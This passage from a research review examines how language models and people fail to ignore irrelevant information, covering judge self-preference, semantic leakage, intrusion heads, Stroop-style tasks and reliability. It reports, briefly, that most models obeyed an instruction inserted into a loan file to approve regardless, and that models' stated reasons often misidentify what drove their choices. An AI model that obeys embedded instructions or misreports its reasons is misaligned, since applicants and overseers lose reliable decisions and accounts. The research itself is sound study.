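Labels had a much clearer effect. For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with others that it had scored about equally in the blind test. They then labeled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, regardless of its real origin. On average, a selection scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own than when labeled as another model's, while its real origin made a difference of only 0.02 points. Six judges raised the scores of work labeled as their own and lowered the scores of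 work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

In a follow-up with research proposals, the own-work label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Chae and colleagues do not mention any instruction to ignore the labels. They compared judgments with and without the label, so their experiment cannot show whether such an instruction would have helped.

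### Someone else's koalas

The labels above describe the text that the model has to judge, but unrelated information in the prompt can also affect the answer. *Semantic leakage* is a model's tendency to write things related in meaning to an irrelevant word in the prompt. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow and asked what he does for a living may answer that he drives a school bus.

One explanation is that the model is trying to build a coherent picture of the man. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by assigning the irrelevant concept to a different person. They wrote 246 concept prompts in three configurations, for a total of 738:

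- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

They compared each completion with one written for the second sentence alone, and used software to measure which was closer in meaning to "koalas". The *leak rate* is the share of comparisons in which the completion written after the koala sentence is closer, with ties counting as half. Without leakage, it should be about 50%.

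All nine models stayed above 50% even when Henry liked the koalas and the question was about Michael. Four of them leaked more in this case than when both sentences were about the same person. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the prompts included an instruction to ignore the koalas.

The result is evidence against the idea that leakage depends on building a profile of one person. The models may not have made a mistake, though, because neighbouring sentences in ordinary writing are usually related, and a writer asked to continue the passage might also choose a food that koalas eat. The leak rate also measures how often a completion moved towards the concept, not how far.

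A second experiment used 124 concepts with a stereotypical link to one gender, such as a cosmetics store. In that example, the direct version described someone shopping at the store, and the indirect version described someone walking past it. The model was asked for the person's likely gender. In the indirect version, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, the shift in answers in the indirect version was 73% as large as in the direct version.

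Probabilities gave a similar result. In four base models, merely having the concept in the scene raised the log-odds of the stereotypical pronoun by an average of 0.66, which nearly doubles the odds. The average increase was 0.81 when the person engaged with the concept. A swap test that changes only an applicant's description could therefore miss leakage from something else in the file, such as the address of a neighbouring business.

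### How an irrelevant sentence lowers the right answer

Irrelevant text can also make a factual answer less likely without suggesting another one. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how different sentences placed before it changed the *logit* of "Berlin", which is the score that the model converts into a probability.

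| Preceding sentence | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the score for "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich. This is only one example, and a lower score makes "Berlin" less probable only if it falls relative to the scores of other words. But the four base models in the study's later experiments, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, also became less accurate on maths problems and reading questions when the researchers added irrelevant material. None of the experiments, as described, included an instruction to ignore that material.

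To find the source of the loss, the researchers looked at *attention heads*, the units that compute a transformer's weighted sums. They searched for heads that gave weight to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the right answer when that sentence was present. They call these *intrusion heads*.

Each head's output has two parts: P, which comes from the irrelevant sentence, and U, which comes from the rest of the prompt. P mostly promoted words related to computers and had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because U became weaker. This fits how attention works, since a head's weights add up to 1 and any weight on the irrelevant sentence leaves less for the rest of the prompt.

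The researchers then blocked these heads from reading the added text. If the text had received a share a of a head's weight, blocking it changes the output from P + U to

U / (1 − a).

With a = 0.4, for example, P disappears and the contribution of the remaining text grows by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

Blocking about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks, so these heads are an important part of the cause but not all of it. If irrelevant text had lowered a score from 80% to 60%, recovering 57% of the loss would bring it back to about 71%. Blocking the top twenty heads recovered only about 31%, probably because some of the additional heads also carry useful information.

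The method still requires someone to mark which part of the prompt is context, but not to separate the useful passages in it from the useless ones, because other heads retrieve most of the useful evidence. The method would not help with the shop's reviews, where the same words convey both the style and the opinion.

### The reasons a model gives

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well a model can report which properties it used in a decision. The model chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that had mattered most. They did not tell it to ignore any of the attributes.

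The researchers used 400 problems to estimate how strongly each attribute influenced a model's choices. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its estimated weight multiplied by the difference between the two options on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1.0. If the chosen drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety 2.0. Safety is the main driver of this choice, although efficacy has the larger weight.

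On 100 new problems, this method predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute the models named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. At most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option, so a random guess among those would match at least a third of the time.

Some mismatches also reflect cases where two attributes had similar influence on the choice. When the two largest contributions were most similar, the attribute the model named differed from the one the method identified in 42% of cases, compared with 11% when the leading attribute was furthest ahead. To see which was more often right, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the method had identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The models' reports were therefore informative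 but less accurate than an analysis of their choices.

Reasoning before answering seems to have helped some models report more accurately. Agreement between the models' reports and the inferred driver rose in GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B for drugs, policies and software. It fell in Ministral-3-14B, whose reasoning version is a separate model.

The models did well with obviously irrelevant properties. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named the new attribute in at most 0.3% of cases. It was the inferred main driver of the choice in at most 1.6%. The attribute could still have had a small influence, since it can affect a choice without being the largest contributor. But the results suggest that models can disregard some properties without being told to, and that properties with a plausible link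 to quality, such as an author's education, are more likely to leak into their judgments.

### What the remedies achieve

Telling models to ignore information has worked poorly so far, but there have been few tests. The experiment with race and gender covers only two models, both more than a year old by December 2026, and the Stroop results from Qwen2-VL show that performance can depend heavily on the exact wording. People also find it hard to disregard what they already know.

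Reasoning before the verdict has a modest effect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. One test paired answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with headings, lists and bold type. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. Without any remedy, it ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leaving ties aside, 0.76 means the judge chose the formatted version 88% of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time.

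Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. The test used only 50 pairs, each shown in both orders, so these reductions are suggestive but uncertain. Reasoning also made GPT-4o favour longer answers by 0.26, when it had been almost neutral about length, with a score of −0.04. Soumik recommends either standardising the formatting or telling judges to disregard it, but none of the strategies described includes that instruction.

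A remedy can improve a judge without reducing leakage. Soumik's most successful strategy on everyday questions combined reasoning with a scoring guide and ran each comparison in both orders. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%, but the model's preference for formatted answers went from 0.68 to 0.73. A company that checked only agreement with people would miss that formatting still had as much influence as before.

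Zhou and colleagues found that judges with strong reasoning abilities, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were among the hardest to mislead, each changing about 12% of its right verdicts to wrong ones. Kimi-K2-Instruct, a general-purpose model that does not reason at length first, did about as well, so something other than reasoning may explain the low rates. Models trained specifically as judges tended to do worse. Zhou and colleagues report that further training on answers with misleading features reduced these biases.

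Models can also be trained to follow instructions about what to ignore. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Focus on This, Not That!*, trained models on texts with instructions to focus on one feature, ignore another, or both. The correct answer depended on the instruction. In the shop example, the correct answer for a glowing informal review would be "positive" if the model were told to ignore formality. If it were told to focus on formality, the correct answer would be whichever label the training associated with informal writing, perhaps "negative". In their controlled datasets, the misleading feature was unrelated to the true label, so a model could not succeed by always relying on the same feature.

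Lamb and colleagues report that the trained models followed these instructions, even for features absent from training. This is closer to instructed focus than anything the judge studies measured, because the model has to use a feature under one instruction and ignore it under another. However, the training rewards the right label, and a model can give the right label while its margin still shifts with formality. A stricter test would compare the trained model's margins when it is told to ignore a feature with its margins after deletion.

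A deleted attribute cannot influence the model's judgment, provided that the deletion is complete and the model judges the result in a fresh call. Christian and Mazor also tested deletion within a conversation. The model first saw the full scenario, then a version without race and gender, and had to judge only the second. Differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the average distance from a truly blind answer was 7.25 nats for GPT-4.1 and 3.81 for Qwen, larger than with no remedy.

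The experimenters then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. GPT-4.1 never named the person's race or gender in these prompts, but a third of its prompts still contained a gendered pronoun, as did 78% of Qwen's. It is therefore safer to have a person or a separate program delete this information. When the experimenters supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, the models mostly adopted it, though they sometimes chose the user's opinion instead.

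Labels such as dates and authors' names are easy to delete, but formality is harder to remove because every sentence has some style. The shop could remove this leakage by having another model rewrite all its reviews in one neutral style. But rewriting can soften an opinion, as the example from Yu and colleagues showed, so the shop could change some of the opinions it wanted to measure.

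## Human failures of attention and the predictions they make for models

The studies of model judges found leakage mainly by trying one label or sentence after another. Psychologists know a good deal about when people fail to ignore something, and testers can use that knowledge to predict when models will fail too. A prediction is supported if changing the same condition affects models in the same direction as people, and contradicted if the effect is absent or reversed. It is untested if nobody has changed that condition for a model.

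### Making the ignored property easier to tell apart

People read words faster than they name colours, even when the words and colours don't conflict. In Stroop's 1935 experiment, participants took about 63 seconds to name the colours of 100 squares and 41 seconds to read 100 colour words printed in black. When the words were printed in conflicting colours, reading them took 43 seconds and naming the ink colours took 110. Algom and Chajut argue that the words interfered because they were easier to tell apart than the colours, not because people habitually read.

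Small changes to fonts and colours can make either the words or the colours easier to tell apart, while the words stay legible and the colours recognisable. The usual Stroop effect appears when the words are easier to tell apart and disappears when the two are matched. When the colours are easier, the ink interferes with reading more than the word interferes with colour naming, which psychologists call a reverse Stroop effect. Algom and Chajut also cite a comparison of 35 published results, in which the advantage of words over colours in the absence of conflict correlated at 0.78 with the size of the Stroop effect. Differences in that advantage would therefore account for about 60% of the variation in the effect's size between results.

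A model's Stroop effect should likewise shrink, and eventually reverse, as the ink colors become easier to tell apart than the words. This prediction is untested, because no published study seems to have made the colors and words equally easy for a model to tell apart.

The closest result in text comes from the glossary experiment, in which Wang redefined familiar words. Across the 11 models and four types of redefinition, each extra nat of preference for the familiar answer went with 0.086 nats more interference. But this preference measures how strong a habit is, so the result fits Algom and Chajut's explanation no better than the one they reject. In the CLIP experiment, scrambling the word's letters greatly reduced its influence. Scrambling also destroys the word, though, whereas the words in the human experiments stayed readable.

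To test the prediction, an experimenter could have a model name the ink colour of XXXX and read colour words printed in black, then compare the log-probability margins on the two tasks. Replacing red and green inks with red and orange should lower the margin for ink naming, and a blurrier font should lower it for reading. If the Stroop effect persisted when the two margins were equal, a difference in how easily the model distinguishes colours and words could not fully explain the effect in that model.

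### Learning from a correlation

People show a smaller Stroop effect when 80% of the trials in a block are incongruent than when 20% are, a finding known as the *proportion-congruent effect*. One explanation is that frequent conflict makes people concentrate harder on the ink. Another, the *contingency account*, is that people learn which answer usually goes with each word. If RED is mostly in red ink, the word is a good clue to the answer, but it misleads people on the few trials where the ink is green. In a mostly incongruent block, GREEN may usually appear in red, so the word becomes a clue to "red" and the Stroop effect shrinks.

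Even in a block with equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials, the word can help predict the ink. Algom and Chajut describe the most common design, which has four words, four inks and 72 trials. Only four of the 16 combinations are congruent, so to make half the trials congruent, the experimenter has to show each congruent combination nine times and each incongruent one three times. RED then appears 18 times, nine of them in red. Someone who sees RED and guesses red ink will be right 50% of the time, compared with 25% if words and inks were paired at random. In the same literature, the Stroop effect tended to be larger when the word and ink were more strongly correlated (r = 0.69).

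Lorentz, McKibben and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling Genuine Semantic Stroop Effects in Reading from Contingency Effects*, measured how much of the Stroop effect comes from how often a word appears in a particular colour. They tested 24 students with nine colours. Each colour word appeared eight times in its own colour and once in each of the others. Each also had a partner, such as "blow" for "blue", that named no colour but appeared in the same colours equally often.

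| Word and ink | Showings of each pairing | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" in blue | 8 | 660 ms |
| "blow" in blue | 8 | 699 ms |
| "blow" in another colour | 1 | 764 ms |
| "blue" in another colour | 1 | 810 ms |

The difference between congruent and incongruent colour words was 150 milliseconds. The partner words, which cannot match or contradict an ink, also showed a difference of 65 milliseconds. Some of the partner words' difference may come from sound, because "blow" begins like "blue" and could help a person start saying the answer. But the colour words produced a larger difference than their partners, so frequency cannot explain the whole Stroop effect.

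The corresponding prediction for a model is that worked examples in a prompt can teach it to use a property it has been told to ignore. If all the positive reviews in the examples are formal and all the negative ones are informal, the model should be more likely to label a new review "positive" when it is formal. No published study seems to have varied the proportion of congruent examples given to a language model, so this prediction is also untested.

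The closest result is the near-zero accuracy on incongruent words in Patel and colleagues' mixed lists. This matches the direction of the human effect, but a run of congruent words could lower accuracy by making the task look like reading, even if the model had not learned to associate particular words with particular inks.

A cleaner test would give the model 16 labelled reviews before each new one, with the same instruction to ignore formality. In two sets of labelled reviews, style would be paired with verdict as in the two correlated blocks of the filtering test. In a third, each verdict would have equal numbers of formal and informal reviews. If the model learns the correlation, the effect of formality on its margin should move in opposite directions after the two correlated sets. The tester could repeat the experiment with a property that has no natural link to satisfaction, such as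 whether the order number is odd or even, which would serve the same purpose as "blow".

A shop that writes its own examples should balance them for formality whatever the result. Models are supposed to learn from examples, so an unbalanced set gives the model a reason to use formality even though it has been instructed not to.

### Less interference after a conflict

People usually respond faster to an incongruent trial when the previous trial was also incongruent, which is called the *Gratton effect* or *conflict adaptation*. One conflict may prepare people for the next, but when there are few stimuli, the effect could also come from repetition. In a flanker task with two targets and two kinds of flanker, half of the incongruent trials that follow an incongruent trial are exact copies of it. Algom and Chajut describe an experiment by Mayr and colleagues in which the effect appeared only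 for these copies, and a second experiment in which it disappeared when no stimulus was immediately repeated. Later attempts to remove repetition have had mixed results.

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested for this effect in 13 open models that accept images. Each image contained two coloured words, and the model had to name both inks in order. Hu measured the log-probability of the correct second colour. The two words shared no colour, either as a word or as an ink, so exact repetition cannot explain the results.

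Twelve of the 13 models assigned a higher probability to the correct answer for an incongruent second word when the first word was also incongruent. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, answered every item correctly, so the task may have been too easy to show the effect. These results support the prediction, at least for pairs of words in one image.

The cause may still differ from the human one. Both words are in the image from the start, so the "previous trial" is not over when the model reaches the next one. Hu also points out that conflict may help a model understand the task. If the first item is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only colour naming, whereas the answer "red" to RED in red ink fits both colour naming and reading.

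XXXX in blue ink would be a useful first item because the answer "blue" fits only colour naming, and there is no colour word to conflict with it. If XXXX helped with the second word as much as RED in blue ink did, making the task clearer would be enough to explain the effect. If it helped less, the conflict itself would probably matter.

Hu also found a group of internal features in InternVL 3.5 4B that were more active on the second word when the first was incongruent. Removing them had little effect on congruent items but greatly increased errors on incongruent ones:

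| First word | Errors on an incongruent second word | Errors after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

These features help the model name the right ink colour under conflict. They cannot be the only source of the adaptation, because even with the features removed, the model made far fewer errors after an incongruent first word. They are also active in many unrelated contexts, and without them the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, so removing them may have disrupted more than the handling of conflict.

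### A memory load

People find it harder to ignore distractors while they are remembering other information. *Load effect of visual working memory on distractor interference* (Gunduz and Ozkan Ceylan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Lavie and colleagues had people remember either one digit or six during a flanker task. The flankers interfered more when people had six digits to remember. The proposed reason is that people need working memory, which holds information briefly while they use it, to prioritize the target. *Domain-Specific Control of Selective Attention* describes a related experiment by de Fockert and colleagues, in which people classified names as those of politicians or pop stars while ignoring photographs of faces. When they had more digits to remember, brain areas involved in seeing faces responded more strongly to the photographs.

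The effect of load on distraction depends on the kind of load. Konstantinou, Beal and colleagues (2014), in *Working memory load and distraction*, distinguish load that uses up control from load that fills visual memory. In their experiments, flankers interfered less when people had to remember four coloured squares instead of one, though Yao and colleagues later found no effect of visual load in nine experiments. The review *Beyond perceptual load and dilution* adds that load has less influence on distractors that people expect or that are not very noticeable.

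Adding six digits to a model's prompt would reproduce Lavie's experiment poorly, because a person has to keep the digits in mind while a model can use the prompt at any time. In a word-learning task from *CogBattery*, models recalled an average of 13.5 out of 16 words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people. A useful load for a model would have to require computation as well as storage.

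Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, used arithmetic as the load. Seven models read sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and answered questions such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" The right answer is no, but a model that relies on what usually happens in bars will say yes. Plausibility is therefore the irrelevant dimension. The models read each sentence in one of three forms:

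- the plain sentence;
- the sentence with sums scattered among its words, which the model had to ignore;
- the same mixture, but with instructions to solve the sums before answering.

If load makes plausibility harder to ignore, solving the sums should lower accuracy more on implausible sentences than on plausible ones. This happened with GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini on most types of sentence, although o3-mini and o4-mini still got almost everything right. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse when the prompt included sums they were told to ignore, and having to solve the sums made no significant further difference.

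Emura and Sugawara also analysed results from 14 people. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points with plain sentences, 3.5 with sums to ignore and 6.4 with sums to solve. The load account predicts this pattern, but the group was too small for statistical tests.

Lavie's prediction is still untested on models, because the study contains no flankers or conflicting words to ignore. Its indirect evidence is mixed, since three models showed the expected effect of load and four did not. The results for those four suggest that scattered material is hard to ignore in itself, but the sums also broke up the sentences, which could make the sentences hard to read even for a model that ignored the sums completely.

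A closer test would add a sum to the letter flanker task and make one answer depend on both. For example, the model could have to swap the A and L keys whenever the total is odd. It would have to answer without written reasoning, since otherwise it could finish the sum before starting on the letters. Easy sums would impose a low load and hard sums a high load, and the predicted congruity effect is larger with hard sums.

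### Told not to mention a white bear

In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. Most could not keep it out of their minds. When they were later allowed to think about white bears, they did so more often than people who had been allowed to from the start. Wegner argued that such *ironic* effects occur because people have to keep checking for the forbidden thought, which brings it to mind.

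Banning a topic might make it more active inside a model than simply mentioning it would. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B with 17 concepts and 136 requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment." They gave the model these requests with an instruction to include the concept, a ban on mentioning it, a ban on mentioning an unrelated concept such as flowers, or no added instruction.

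Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes to detect each concept in the model's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the tokens associated with the concept, the average score in layer 4 was 0.88 for prompts that banned the concept, 0.87 for prompts with instructions to include it and 0.07 for prompts that did not mention it. In the deeper layers they reported, the score was slightly lower for bans than for instructions to include the concept. The much lower score for prompts without the concept is not surprising, since even "do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear". Bans that described the concept without naming it also raised the scores, but a description of a white bear carries much of the same meaning.

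One result does look like the human effect. At the last token of the prompt, the layer 3 score was 0.67 after a ban on the concept and 0.37 after an instruction to include it. But the example ban ends with "white bear", while the instruction to include it ends with "in the description". The concept is therefore closer to the measured token in the ban, which could produce the difference without any ironic effect.

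On average, the model gave slightly less attention weight to the concept's tokens after a ban on the concept than after an instruction to include it. Some attention heads gave those tokens more weight after the ban, and the largest increase was about 0.07, in a head in layer 14. The average weight did not differ reliably between a ban on the concept and a ban on something unrelated, but that comparison had only seven matched cases.

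**Output.** The table shows how often the generated text named the concept, and how similar in meaning it was to the concept.

| Instruction | Texts that named the concept | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include the concept | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention the concept | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not mention something unrelated | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The zero may come from the method, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded texts that broke the ban. They analysed 375 texts written after a ban and 408 in each of the other conditions in the table. If all 33 missing texts named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, not far below the 10% rate with no instruction.

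Similarity was higher after a ban than with no instruction, which they interpret as a sign that the concept still influenced the text. But similarity was even higher when the ban concerned something unrelated. An instruction not to mention flowers does not name white bears, so naming the concept cannot explain that increase. A ban of any kind may change the text in ways that raise the score, so these figures do not show that a ban draws the model towards the banned concept.

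*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports stronger effects. Mann, Saxena and colleagues gave nine open models 5,000 prompts that named a topic, banned a word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They counted it as rebound when the banned word was more probable than its average after the longest continuations. Most models showed rebound soon after the ban, but GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound or even the reverse.

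A word may be more probable simply because it appeared recently. Telling a model to mention the Eiffel Tower might raise the probability of "Eiffel" as much as telling it not to, and a comparison with later positions cannot rule this out. The measure must also average zero after the longest continuations, whatever the ban does, so it is a poor test of whether more intervening text strengthens the effect.

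Most of the probe results contradict the prediction that a ban makes a concept more active than an instruction to include it. There is good support for the weaker claim that a banned concept remains detectable inside the model, but this would be true of almost anything in a prompt. Neither study tested the later rebound that Wegner found. A tester could do so by lifting the ban halfway through a conversation, counting mentions of the concept after that point, and comparing the count with one from a conversation in which the concept had come up equally often without a ban.

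### Orders to disregard evidence

Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard evidence they have heard, for example because the police obtained it unlawfully. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and an instruction to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence. Some experiments have found that the instruction increased the evidence's influence.

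If models fail as people do, a model told to disregard something in a file should still be influenced by it. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested this with eight models and nine decisions about loans, medical priority and grade appeals. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 and needed 680. The file also contained either a moving story of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length, and the instructions made such material inadmissible.

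The story changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Chun and Elkins put the effect of inadmissible evidence on jurors at a Cohen's *h* of 0.30 to 0.45, which is a rise of about 15 to 22 points if half of the jurors would otherwise convict. Only 2.9% of the models' matched decisions differed between the two versions, so their small average change does not hide many opposite changes. When the decisive facts changed, the models gave the correct new answer 82% of the time, though they did so less reliably in the academic cases.

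This result contradicts the prediction for emotional stories in decisions with a fixed rule. But it is only weak evidence about orders to disregard, because the story had a negligible effect even without one. The task also differs from a juror's, because a juror has to weigh uncertain evidence, while a sad story can't change whether a score of 672 is below 680. And the models did not ignore everything in the file that should have been irrelevant, since seven of the eight complied when the experimenters inserted a direct instruction to approve the application regardless.

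*Judge AI* (2026) found a similar resistance to sympathy when language models decided a legal case. Earlier experiments had given such cases to federal judges and law students. Legally irrelevant sympathy influenced the judges but not the students or the models.

The outcome is different when the irrelevant material looks like evidence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* asked eight models to grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a random number below 4 as its earlier score. Seven of the models gave lower grades in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share that reached the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from the word "revision" or the attempt number in the prompt rather than the earlier score.

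A warning to disregard this information did not reduce its total effect on the grades, although the experimenters tested the warning on only one combination of model and task. In a separate task with company data and labels from human reviewers, the added information changed about 10% of correct judgments to the wrong answer it suggested, but the warning improved accuracy. These results support the prediction, although such warnings sometimes help.

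This contrast suggests the narrower prediction that an instruction to disregard material will fail mainly when the material seems relevant to the answer. An unlawfully obtained confession is still evidence of guilt, and a real earlier score would be evidence of a text's quality. A hardship story is irrelevant to whether 672 is above 680. Even this rule would have exceptions, since *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which model judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

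A direct test would use cases without a clear threshold, such as a burglary with weak evidence. The prompt could contain a confession, a confession with an order to disregard it, or no confession. A second set of prompts would replace the confession with an equally long story about the defendant's childhood. If the narrower prediction is right, a confession the model is told to disregard should shift the probability of "guilty" more than a story it is told to disregard.

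### Where the analogy fails

A model can show the same effect as people for a different reason. Algom and Chajut describe a theory by Eidels in which the human Stroop effect comes from the same kind of race between independent processes that can produce a redundancy gain. Either the word or the ink can give the right answer when RED is in red ink, but only the ink can when RED is in green. A standard transformer has no such race, because it goes through all its layers before it produces a token. A congruity effect in a model therefore needs another cause, such as two sources adding support to the same answer.

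Models also face no time pressure. *CogBattery* includes a go/no-go task, in which people respond to some stimuli and hold back on others. People responded on 21.4% of the trials where they should have held back, but none of the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more did. Because the models had no deadline and no button to press, this result is weak evidence of whether they would resist an unwanted response in a task that was difficult for them.

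People also improve during an experiment. Chen, Tang and Chen (2013), in *Training Reveals the Sources of Stroop and Flanker Interference Effects*, gave 21 students five blocks of 192 Stroop trials. In the first block, the students responded 55 milliseconds slower when the word called for the wrong key than on congruent trials. By the last block, the difference had fallen to 22 milliseconds, with little change in errors. In a flanker task with words, practice instead increased the interference between responses.

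A model gets no practice at a task from separate calls, and its parameters stay the same even during one long conversation. The result of comparing a model with people therefore depends on how much practice the people have had. The same model could show more interference than practised students but less than beginners.

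## Whether the scores measure selective attention

If practice can more than halve a person's Stroop effect, a Stroop score does not measure a fixed property of that person's attention. Models' scores need the same caution. Suppose one of two models the shop is considering has a much smaller congruity effect on the Stroop task. The smaller effect is a reason to prefer that model for labelling reviews only if the Stroop score measures an ability that labelling also requires.

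*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability that testers say it measures. Psychologists look for four kinds of evidence:

- **The task depends on the intended process.** A colour-blind person may do badly on the Stroop task without having any trouble ignoring the word.
- **Related tasks agree.** People with large Stroop effects should also tend to have large flanker effects.
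- **Unrelated tasks agree less.** If Stroop scores follow vocabulary as closely as they follow flanker scores, they probably reflect something more general than attention.
- **The score predicts behaviour elsewhere.** A model with a small congruity effect should also show little leakage when it grades essays or labels reviews.

A large difference between congruent and incongruent trials does not by itself show that the scores measure selective attention. *CogBattery*, citing 2025 work by Bean and colleagues on construct validity in language model benchmarks, treats construct validity and agreement between tasks as needing separate evidence.

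### Attention or control?

Psychologists still disagree about what the Stroop task measures in people. According to Algom and Chajut, researchers treated it as a test of attention from the mid-1960s until around 2000, when many began to treat it as one of *cognitive control*. Parris, Hasshim and colleagues (2021), in *The loci of Stroop effects*, describe control as broader than attention. Control covers everything that keeps thought and behaviour directed at a goal, including switching between tasks, holding back responses and using working memory.

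The main account based on cognitive control is *conflict-monitoring theory*, which Botvinick and colleagues proposed in 2001. In this theory, people detect a conflict when the word and the ink color call for different answers, and then concentrate harder on the color. This would explain why the Stroop effect is smaller after an incongruent trial and in blocks where most trials are incongruent. But learned word-color pairings and repeated stimuli could explain much of both findings.

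Algom, Fitousi and Chajut (2021), in *Can the Stroop effect serve as the gold standard of conflict monitoring*, argue that the stimuli account for the results, mainly because the words are usually easier to tell apart than the ink colors. They also point out that facilitation, the benefit of a matching word, makes up the whole Stroop effect in some experiments, which is hard to explain with a theory about detecting conflict. If conflict monitoring were general, a conflict in the flanker task should also improve people's performance on the Simon task, in which they respond to a stimulus while ignoring its position. Several experiments found no such benefit.

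Algom and Chajut also make a weaker argument from Stroop's original experiment. Every coloured word in it was incongruent, so they say conflict-monitoring theory predicts strong control and little interference, whereas Stroop found a great deal. But the theory only predicts less interference than the same people would have shown on a mixed list, and Stroop did not test them on one.

Algom and colleagues accept that people use control in the ordinary sense when they follow an instruction to name the ink color, but they reject the idea that a special system adjusts attention from trial to trial.

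Parris and colleagues conclude that even a single person's Stroop effect has at least two sources. One is conflict between the information in the word and the information in its ink colour. The other is conflict between the tasks of reading and colour naming, which arises with any string that looks readable. "Table" and the invented word "fanit" both interfere with colour naming, while a row of x's interferes less. Two people with equal Stroop effects could therefore have difficulty with different kinds of conflict.

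The fame of the Stroop test doesn't settle what a model's score means. Patel and colleagues concluded from models' errors on long lists of coloured words that transformers lack executive control. But if models resemble people as Algom and colleagues describe them, the same errors could mean that the models tell words apart more easily than ink colours. If the errors disappeared once the words and colours were equally easy to tell apart, there would be no need to suppose that the models lack a control mechanism.

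### The reliability paradox

Almost everyone shows a Stroop effect, and a project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories found it every time. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains why such a dependable effect may still not be a good measure of who is more distractible.

*Reliability*, in this sense, is how consistently a test ranks people on different occasions. Leaving aside any overall change between sessions,

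reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance).

Suppose a test measures each person's congruity effect with a typical error of 15 milliseconds. If people's true effects have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, reliability is 900 / (900 + 225) = .80. If the standard deviation is only 15, reliability is 225 / (225 + 225) = .50, although the test is just as precise. When people's true effects are very similar, an experimenter can easily show that the effect exists but will struggle to rank people by its size.

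Hedge and colleagues gave two groups of about 50 students the Stroop and flanker tasks twice, three weeks apart, with 720 trials per task each time. The table shows the reliability of the difference between incongruent and congruent trials.

| Score | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, response time | .60 | .66 |
| Stroop, errors | .48 | .44 |
| Flanker, response time | .40 | .57 |
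| Flanker, errors | .58 | .72 |

By common standards, a reliability of .60 is good and .80 is excellent. The lower figures are partly due to the subtraction. In the first group, response times on the flanker task had a reliability of .74 on congruent trials and .66 on incongruent ones, but only .40 for the difference between them. Some people are quick on both kinds of trial. Subtracting one time from the other removes this stable difference between people but keeps the measurement error from both.

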